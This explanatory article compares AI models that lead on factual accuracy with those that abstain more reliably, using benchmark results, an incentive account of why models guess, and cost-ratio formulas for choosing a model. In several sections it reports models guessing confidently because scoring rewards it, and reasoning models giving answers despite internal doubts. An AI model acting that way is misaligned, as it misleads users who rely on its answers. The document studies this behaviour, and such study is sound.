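# Choosing which AI model to deploy when one is more accurate and another abstains more reliably

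## What does it mean to lead on accuracy or on abstention?

Large language models produce fluent answers whether or not they have the facts, which is a nuisance in many uses but a hazard when a clinic is checking a dose or a lawyer is checking a statute. People choosing a model for such work want it to give the right answer as often as possible and to indicate plainly when it has none. Published tests measure both, and the model that ranks first on one often ranks much lower on the other.

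### Right, wrong and abstained

A model asked a factual question can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer, for instance by saying it does not know. Testers count these outcomes over a set of questions and calculate all other measures from the counts. The example below uses two imaginary models given the same 100 questions.

| | How to work it out | Model A | Model B |
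|---|---|---|---|
| Right | count | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong | count | 8 | 20 |
| Abstained | count | 2 | 30 |
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 90% | 50% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 8% | 20% |
| Coverage | (right + wrong) ÷ all questions | 98% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 92% | 71% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 80% | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share that it answers wrongly. An abstention lowers accuracy but does not count as an error. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, whether correctly or not. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, which is the accuracy a user would see if abstentions were hidden. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either answered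 wrongly or abstained on.

That last measure causes most of the confusion. In ordinary talk about AI, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a reader who meets a hallucination rate of 80% will probably conclude that four answers in five are false. Model A has that rate, and 92% of its answers are right. It missed only ten questions and guessed on eight of them. Model B guessed on a smaller share of its misses, but it had fifty misses to guess on, and it ended with 20 errors to Model A's 8. The connection is simple arithmetic:

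error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Model A's error rate across all questions is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%, and Model B's is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. A hallucination rate does not indicate how many errors a model makes unless the model's accuracy is also given.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better for every user. A model with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a rate of 20%. If it is improved to correctly answer 20 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes, the counts become 70, 10 and 20, and the rate rises to 33%.

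The model declined those 20 questions needlessly, since it could have answered them correctly. The table doesn't show this because it counts needless and wise abstentions together. To tell them apart, a tester has to make the model answer the questions it declined and then mark the answers. Needless abstentions matter when deciding which model leads on abstention, because a model that abstains well both declines when it would be wrong and answers when it would be right. The hallucination rate measures only the first of these, so a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

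### How AA-Omniscience tests models

Most of the figures that follow come from a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, a standard set of test questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its original design, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, removed those that were too easy or had more than one defensible answer, and reworded others. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

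The models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The instructions tell them to give only the answer and to be clear if they do not know it, since that is better than a wrong answer. A model that follows these instructions will sometimes decline a question it would have got right. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore depends both on how much a model can recall and on how often it attempts an answer, so a model that often declines may be able to recall more than its accuracy suggests.

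A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with those of human markers more closely than the other models' grades did. "Partially correct" is for an answer at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 for the coal coke. Some borderline cases are marked in ways a user might not expect. A reply of "1.5" counts as incorrect if the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program. If a model says it doesn't know but offers two candidate names, its reply counts as not attempted, even when one of the names is right.

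From these grades the firm computes a single score, the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Partial answers and abstentions add nothing to the score. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. The imaginary Model A would score 82 and Model B 30. The index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, and Jackson and colleagues concede that this choice has an awkward result, since a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest a penalty of half a point as a possible revision. However, even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

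### The first results

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero on its index. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but was only 16% accurate. Anthropic's larger Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the index with 4.8 points. Its accuracy was 36%, and Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives its hallucination rate as 48%.

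By the formula above, GPT-5 got about 49 of every 100 questions wrong, Grok 4 about 39, Claude 4.1 Opus about 31 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 22. Haiku made the fewest errors because it abstained on most questions, and it got only 16 right. Leaving partial answers aside, its selective accuracy was about 42%, slightly below the 44% of GPT-5, which habitually guessed. When Haiku did answer, its answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

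The leading model also varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

Within weeks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model with a very different profile, took the top of the index. Its hallucination rate was 88%, but its accuracy was high enough to outweigh the guessing, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. The hallucination rate is often misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. The two figures can't both be true on that definition, since a model with 88% of its answers wrong could get at most 12% of the questions right. The benchmark instead divides wrong answers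 by all the questions the model did not get right. Gemini 3 Pro missed 46 questions in 100 and gave a wrong answer to about 40 of them, which leaves the index score of about 13 that the article reports.

### The standings in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then, and the test has changed too. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new edition of its overall ranking and introduced AA-Omniscience version 1.1. The firm had removed questions that had become too easy and all those it had made public, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. The set now has 3,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods. The index is now called "net score".

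Scores moved by only about two points on average between the two versions, but a single model's score can move much more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version in September, and its rate on the new version is 4%. Figures from the two versions are not comparable, so the table below uses version 1.1 throughout.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
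|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | highest | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | second highest | 59% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | – | – | – |

The figures for Carbon, Argon and Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). Those for Fable 5.1 come from the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood at the start of November. All are results at each model's highest effort setting, which allows the most computation per question. "About" marks a figure calculated from the others. For Opus 5.5, the article gives the net score (0.48) and the hallucination rate (0.50) but not the accuracy, *a*. Solving *a* − 0.50 × (1 − *a*) = 0.48 gives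 an accuracy of about 0.65.

A dash marks a figure that is not given in the text of the firm's articles, and the missing figures are for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking, with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Gemini 4 Neon ranked third at its release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A buyer can infer little about abstention from either rank, because AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of the index and two thirds of that share is for accuracy. Neon could have ranked third whether it abstains as Argon does or guesses often, so a buyer who cares about the difference should look up or measure its AA-Omniscience results before assuming that it behaves like other Gemini models.

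Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate as 59% and ranks the model second on accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. If that ranking still included Fable 5.1, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy must be around 68% or higher, which means at most 19 wrong answers in 100. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a lower hallucination rate of 50%, but its accuracy was no higher than 66%, according to the leaderboard, so it gave at least 17 wrong answers in 100. The hallucination rate could therefore have risen nine points with almost no change in the number of errors, or even a small fall.

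In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) wrongly gives Carbon's rate as 4.2%, while the testing firm itself reports 11%. Voss describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. That description fits Argon, which has 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, so Voss most likely confused the two models.

Among the four models with complete figures, the more accurate a model is, the higher its hallucination rate. Unlike in the imaginary example, the models with low hallucination rates also make far fewer errors, because the gaps between the rates are so wide. Their answers are also more dependable. Selective accuracy, again leaving partial answers aside, is roughly 96% for Argon and 93% for Carbon, compared with 79% for Opus 5.5 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Carbon has the best net score of the four because it has most of Argon's restraint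 and gives up only some accuracy. However, at the end of October Google was offering Carbon only to selected users.

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, 46, but Fable 5.1 answers far more questions. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers 68 correctly and 22 wrongly and leaves about 10 without a full answer. Argon answers 48 correctly and 2 wrongly and leaves about 50 without a full answer. (GPT-6 Astra and Argon had a similar near-tie on the older version.) Choosing Fable 5.1 over Argon therefore means 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones, which cancel out because the net score weights them equally. That weighting might well suit a student revising for a quiz, but it almost certainly wouldn't suit a hospital pharmacy.

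## Why is the most accurate model often not the one that abstains best?

To answer a factual question from memory, a model needs recall, the ability to reproduce facts it learned in training. To abstain well, it also needs self-knowledge, a reliable internal sign of whether the answer it is about to give is right. Better recall doesn't automatically bring better self-knowledge, and it can make right answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Someone who has never studied chemistry can safely decline every chemistry question, but a student halfway through a degree remembers some things correctly and others wrongly, and has to work out which are which.

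Test results from late 2025 are consistent with this. Larger models tended to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience, but The Decoder reported that hallucination rate was not correlated with size. General ability was also a poor predictor of a model's score on the benchmark's index. Jackson and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, by then well behind the leaders on general tests, scored better on the index than some more capable models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking.

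### How right-or-wrong marking favors guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on incentives. The paper explains both why models first produce false statements and why later training fails to remove them. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

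A language model starts by learning to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the text contains none. They compare producing statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns each statement a probability, and statements above a certain cutoff can count as valid. The proof connects the two tasks:

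share of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

The sorting error is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly when half are valid and half are random errors. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small.

A person's birthday, for example, has one true date and 364 false ones, so V/E is tiny. A name gives no clue to the date, so a model can't tell the true date from the false ones unless the training text included it, and the sorting error is large. A pretrained model will therefore produce false birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many never appear. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since those appear over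 and over.

This explains the errors a model makes right after pretraining. Developers then train it further and could teach it to abstain when unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Any chance above zero favors guessing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, which gives versions that guess an advantage at each stage. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its rubric may score "I don't know" below an answer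 with factual errors.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
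| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often rather than from better recall.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A long-standing remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better only if p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, which the AA-Omniscience net score uses, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. No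 single penalty suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator.

A simple safeguard, tested on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, shows how marking affects a developer's choices. The model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On plain SimpleQA questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to about 9%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With an open rubric, it improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The procedure changes at zero penalty, where the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains, so that gain comes from having a second try.

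Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models still abstained too little without the safeguard and scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained from every question.

Kalai and colleagues raise the objection that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still guess in ordinary use. This is less of a problem for an organization that deploys a model, since it can put the penalty in the standing instructions. Kalai and colleagues also argue against leaving the main benchmarks alone and adding more tests of hallucination, because a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Better recall won't eliminate the problem either, since OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*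 points out that some real questions have no answer to recall.

A harder objection is that the incentive argument explains why models generally tend to guess, but not why they differ. The leading developers all compete on much the same leaderboards, yet in autumn 2026 their models' hallucination rates ranged from 4% to about 69%, so developers evidently have some freedom to resist the pressure to reward guessing.

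Scoring has also begun to change, since the overall index from Artificial Analysis gives some weight to the hallucination rate. For a model with Gemini 4 Argon's results, an extra guess would raise the combined score on the index's two AA-Omniscience components only if the guess were more likely to be right than wrong. But for a model with Claude Fable 5.1's results, replacing an abstention with even a correct answer would slightly lower that score, because the model's wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

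### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA ask questions that have answers. People also ask questions that don't, or that leave out something essential, such as how much prednisone to give a dog on 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. They took 17 datasets from earlier research and made three more by deleting the necessary background from mathematics and science problems. The questions fall into six overlapping kinds:

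- the answer is unknown to anyone
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the background leaves out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight
- the user's intention is unclear

The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, so a caveat or a note about what is missing counts. A small model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had also marked.

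Models did almost perfectly at abstaining on one set of questions with unknown answers, but they abstained on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference to abstention, even between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason through a problem in writing before they answer made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on, and the models often invented background missing from the questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention didn't change on one dataset and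 got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. Reasoning training often rewards final answers that a program can verify, so a model has little reason to point out that a problem can't be solved. This is the exam incentive again, applied during training. The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. At least part of the failure therefore seems to be that models don't act on information they already have. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without significantly increasing needless abstentions.

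All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the finding no longer holds as a general rule. When Artificial Analysis ran Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon with high reasoning, they had the two lowest hallucination rates of any model on AA-Omniscience. But that benchmark contains only questions that have answers, so its results don't show whether the newest models would notice that the dog's weight is missing.

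### Better self-knowledge or more reluctance?

A model can have a low hallucination rate because it reliably distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, or simply because it declines often. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines half of them.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
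| Declines 50 at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 60% |
| Declines 50 with good self-knowledge | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% | 90% |

Declining at random lowers the hallucination rate from 100% to 29%, but the remaining answers are no more reliable than before. An extreme case may be MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that had the lowest rate, 1%, on an older leaderboard for the benchmark that Jackson and colleagues designed. A model that small can't recall many specialist facts, so it most likely reached 1% by declining almost every question.

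Selective accuracy shows the difference in this example because recall is the same in every row. It is harder to interpret between real models, since a model with better recall will have higher selective accuracy even if its self-knowledge is no better. A fairer test is to make each model answer the questions it declined. The SimpleQA figures allow a rough version of this test. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, about 43% of its answers were right. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions but only about 6 right ones, so roughly 9% of the answers it had withheld were right. This wide gap is a sign of real self-knowledge. The gap was narrower for Claude Opus 4.5, which got about 55% of its voluntary answers right and at least a quarter of those it had withheld.

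Accuracy and abstention usually trade off within a single model, but they don't have to across different models. If a model's abilities stay fixed and it declines more often, it can't gain right answers, and it will lose some unless it can perfectly recognize which of its answers would be wrong. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models and also gave the fewest wrong answers, though it did so by knowing more and hardly ever abstained.

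Google's later models are a better test, because they abstain far more. All the figures below are from the older version of AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | about 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 50% | about 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 8 |

The accuracy figures for the two older models come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports the 38-point drop in the hallucination rate between them. Wrong answers fell by about 16 per 100 questions and right answers by only one, which is strong evidence that a model can abstain more reliably without giving up much accuracy. With Argon, which Artificial Analysis measured in September 2026, wrong answers fell by about 15 more,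 but right answers fell by five.

Argon may be less accurate because it abstains needlessly, not because it recalls less. It probably didn't abstain at random, since that would have removed more right answers than wrong ones. But a model no better than 3.1 Pro Preview at judging whether its own answers are right could have produced much the same result by declining to answer whenever its confidence was only moderate.

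Carbon's results on the newer version are compatible with that reading, since it gets many more questions right than Argon with only a few more errors. Either Carbon recalls more facts or Argon abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly. Telling Argon to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would help show which. If few of its guesses were right, that would suggest Argon abstains mostly when it would otherwise be wrong, and a buyer would lose few correct answers.

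## At what ratio of costs does the better choice change?

The choice between a model that answers more questions correctly and one that makes fewer errors depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The cost ratio, k, is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the loss from an abstention, with both losses measured against a correct answer. For example, if a pharmacist spends $10 worth of time looking up the dose when a model abstains, and a wrong answer costs $50 on average to correct, then k is 5. The calculations below assign a loss of 1 to an abstention, k to a wrong answer and 0 to a correct answer.

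### The rule for a single question

Suppose a model has found an answer that has probability p of being right. If the model gives it, the average loss is k(1 − p). If the model abstains, the loss is 1. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when k(1 − p) is no more than 1, which rearranges to:

answer if p ≥ 1 − 1/k

| k | Lowest chance of being right that justifies an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
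| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

At k = 1 a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention, so the model may as well always guess. At high values of k the threshold rises slowly. Going from k = 10 to k = 20 raises it only from 90% to 95%, but that halves the acceptable chance of error, so the model's confidence has to be accurate enough to distinguish those two levels.

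The open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose follow the same rule, with k equal to the penalty plus 1. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore correspond to k = 2, 4 and 10.

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, which could guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), worked out how errors relate to rejections. One result is that, if the machine's probabilities are correct, a tester can calculate its error rate without marking any answers, by counting how many more cases it rejects as the threshold rises. If raising the threshold from 80% to 90% adds ten rejections, each of those cases had a 10% to 20% chance of being wrong, so the machine would have made one or two errors on them. Adding up all such steps above the current threshold gives the expected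 number of errors.

The condition that the probabilities be correct is hard to meet. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. For a language model that is more overconfident about drug doses than about anatomy, the equivalent might be to require 95% stated confidence for doses and 85% for anatomy.

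The simple rule also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's more general cost-based model, in which a classifier abstains if even its best answer has a greater expected loss than abstaining. Suppose a classifier sorts patients into urgent and routine, and estimates a 90% probability that a patient is routine. Calling an urgent patient routine loses 50 units, calling a routine patient urgent loses 2, and abstaining loses 1. "Routine" then has an expected loss of 5 and "urgent" has one of 1.8, so the classifier should abstain despite the 90% probability that the patient is routine.

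*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) applies both forms of the rule to language models that solve math problems. It writes the loss from an abstention as a fraction, λ, of the loss from an error, so λ equals 1/k. Its experiments test a way of checking a model's assumptions, not the threshold itself.

### The break-even ratio for two models

Buyers seldom see a trustworthy probability for each answer, but published tests give enough information to compare two models as a whole. A model with error rate e and abstention rate a loses k·e + a per question on average. Setting the losses of two models equal and solving for k gives the break-even ratio:

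break-even ratio = difference in abstention rates ÷ difference in error rates

Above this ratio the model with fewer errors is the better choice, and below it the model with fewer abstentions is.

On 30 September 2026, Artificial Analysis published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the older version of AA-Omniscience. GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate, while Argon had 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate. The table converts these figures into counts per 100 questions, counting partial answers as abstentions.

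| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 18.9 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 |

Argon abstains on 24.4 more questions and makes 11.4 fewer errors, so the break-even ratio is 24.4 ÷ 11.4, or about 2.1. The next table gives the loss per 100 questions at four values of k, with a last column for a model that abstains on everything.

| k | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Never answering |
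|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 112.5 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 395.5 | 192.5 | 100 |

GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at k = 1.5 and slightly better at k = 2. Argon's loss is nearly 30% lower than Astra's at k = 5 and about half of Astra's at k = 20.

Finding the break-even ratio amounts to applying Chow's rule to a batch of answers. GPT-6 Astra gives about 24.4 more answers per 100 questions than Argon and gets 13 more right, so on net about 53% of its extra answers are right. This is a net figure because the two models don't answer the same questions, and Argon probably gets some right that GPT-6 Astra gets wrong. The 53% matches Chow's threshold at the break-even ratio (k = 2.14 before rounding). A buyer can therefore ask whether answers that are right 53% of the time are worth having, which they probably are for a quiz but are not for a prescription.

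The four published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.3. The published index scores narrow that range to about 2.05 to 2.2. The rounded percentages give GPT-6 Astra a score of about 44, but the firm reports 43, so the model's accuracy must be nearer 62.5% than 63%.

When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through the benchmark ten times, the standard deviation of each model's index score was at most about half a point. Chance variation of that size could reverse the order of the two models at k = 2, where they are about one point apart, but it would typically move the break-even ratio by less than 0.1. Partial answers are harder to account for, because the firm doesn't report how many there were. Counting them as abstentions makes sense if the user would have to look up the exact figure anyway.

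The formula also leaves out the price of the models. On the longer tasks in the firm's overall ranking at that time, Argon cost $3.98 per task at its standard price and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26. If each question cost that much and an abstention cost $20, the 72-cent difference would raise the break-even ratio from 2.1 to about 2.5. Short factual questions should cost far less than those tasks, so price will usually matter only where abstentions are cheap.

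### When neither model is worth using

At k = 5, GPT-6 Astra loses more than a model that never answers, and at k = 20 Argon does too. A buyer always has the option of doing without a model and treating every question as an abstention. That option loses 1 unit per question, so each model has a highest value of k at which it is still worth using:

highest worthwhile k = 1 + accuracy ÷ error rate

The highest cost ratio at which a model is worth using is about 4.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 7.7 for Argon. On questions like these, Argon is the better of the two from about 2.1 upwards, but above 7.7 a buyer should rely on neither. A model is worth using only if its selective accuracy, the share of the answers it gives that are right, is at least Chow's threshold. At k = 7.7 that threshold is 87%, which is also Argon's selective accuracy.

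The limit has risen fast. On the same version of the benchmark, it was only about 2.2 for Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the index in November 2025.

These limits are low partly because the questions are so hard. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert in the field could answer, but most organizations will also have many easy ones. Suppose that only 20 of a buyer's 100 questions are as hard as the benchmark's, and that both models get the other 80 right. Argon would then give 90 right answers and 1.5 wrong ones, and would be worth using up to k = 61. The break-even ratio between the two models would still be 2.1, because easy questions shrink the differences in errors and in abstentions by the same proportion. A hard benchmark can therefore be a fair guide to which of two models is better at a given k, even if it is a poor guide to whether either is good enough.

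A bigger worry is that the leading model can vary by field, so a law firm's break-even ratio could differ greatly from the average over 42 topics.

### When some errors cost more than others

In most organizations, k varies from question to question. If a buyer can't tell in advance which questions are dangerous, the right figure is the average cost of a wrong answer, including rare disasters. Suppose nine questions in ten have k = 1 and the tenth has k = 21. The average is 3, so Argon is the better choice, with a loss of 65 units per 100 questions against about 75 for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who used the typical question's k of 1 would choose GPT-6 Astra instead.

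If staff or software can recognize the dangerous questions beforehand, sending only the ordinary ones to GPT-6 Astra could reduce the combined loss from 65 units per 100 questions to about 43. The loss would be 37 units per 100 on the ordinary questions and 100 per 100 on the dangerous ones, which would bypass both models. This assumes that each model's error rate is the same on both kinds of question. If a model errs more often on the dangerous ones, its average k is higher than a simple count of questions would give.

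### The cost ratios built into published scores

Anyone who ranks models by a single score is accepting a value of k, even if the publisher doesn't state one. Ranking by plain accuracy means accepting k = 1, because accuracy scores a wrong answer and an abstention the same.

The Omniscience Index has a penalty of one point, so its k is 2, and a model's loss per 100 questions at that k is 100 minus its index score. GPT-6 Astra and Argon scored 43 and 42, although one gives two and a half times as many wrong answers as the other. Their scores are similar only because the index's k is so close to their break-even ratio.

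Jackson and colleagues suggest a half-point penalty as a possible revision, which would set k at 1.5. GPT-6 Astra would then score about 54 and Argon about 46, and a model that answered everything and was right half the time would score 25 instead of 0. A four-point penalty would set k at 5, and Argon would score 20 and GPT-6 Astra about −12. Depending on the penalty, the same answers can produce a near-tie or a wide lead for either model.

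When the index launched, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth, which is the correct ranking for a buyer whose k really is 2. For that buyer, all but three of the models tested would have been no better than using no model, and most would have been worse. The suggested revision would raise the scores of models that guess, but it would suit only buyers for whom errors do less harm.

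The firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, treats the same results differently. In version 5, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) 5%. That might seem to favor GPT-6 Astra. On the September figures it would favor Argon, which would earn 9.25 points from the two components to GPT-6 Astra's 8.75. Argon's lead on the non-hallucination rate, 36 points, is so much larger than its 13-point deficit on accuracy that even half the weight is enough. (GPT-6 Astra still ranked seven points higher overall when version 5 appeared, thanks to the other tests in the index.)

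No single k describes this formula. The k for a particular model can be found by comparing the points it would gain by turning an abstention into a right answer with the points it would lose by turning it into a wrong one. This k is about 2.2 near Argon's September figures and more than 5 near GPT-6 Astra's. The index therefore penalizes extra errors more heavily for GPT-6 Astra than for Argon, for reasons unrelated to anyone's costs. Buyers will do better to calculate the loss at their own k, using the accuracy and hallucination rate from the leaderboard.

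### The limit set by human accuracy

In most high-stakes uses an abstention passes the case to a person, who spends time on it and sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose the person is right with probability h, their time costs t, and a mistake costs W whether a person or a model makes it. An abstention then loses t + (1 − h)W on average, so:

k = W ÷ (t + (1 − h)W)

A higher W raises k, but never above 1/(1 − h), because the person's own mistakes also become more expensive. The table shows this for a person whose time costs $20 per case.

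| Cost of a mistake | k if the person is right 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| $1,000 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 14.3 |
| $10,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| $1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 5 | 20 |

For medical work, setting k in the thousands is justified only if abstaining reliably leads to the right answer, even though a death is far worse than a delay. If the clinician who takes over is right 80% of the time, abstaining still leads to a wrong answer 20% of the time, so k can't exceed 5.

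Under Chow's rule with this value of k, the model should answer if its chance of being right is at least h − t/W. When mistakes are very costly, t/W is close to zero, so the model should answer whenever it is at least as likely to be right as the person. When the person's time is a larger part of the cost, the model can be somewhat less reliable than the person and still be the better choice.

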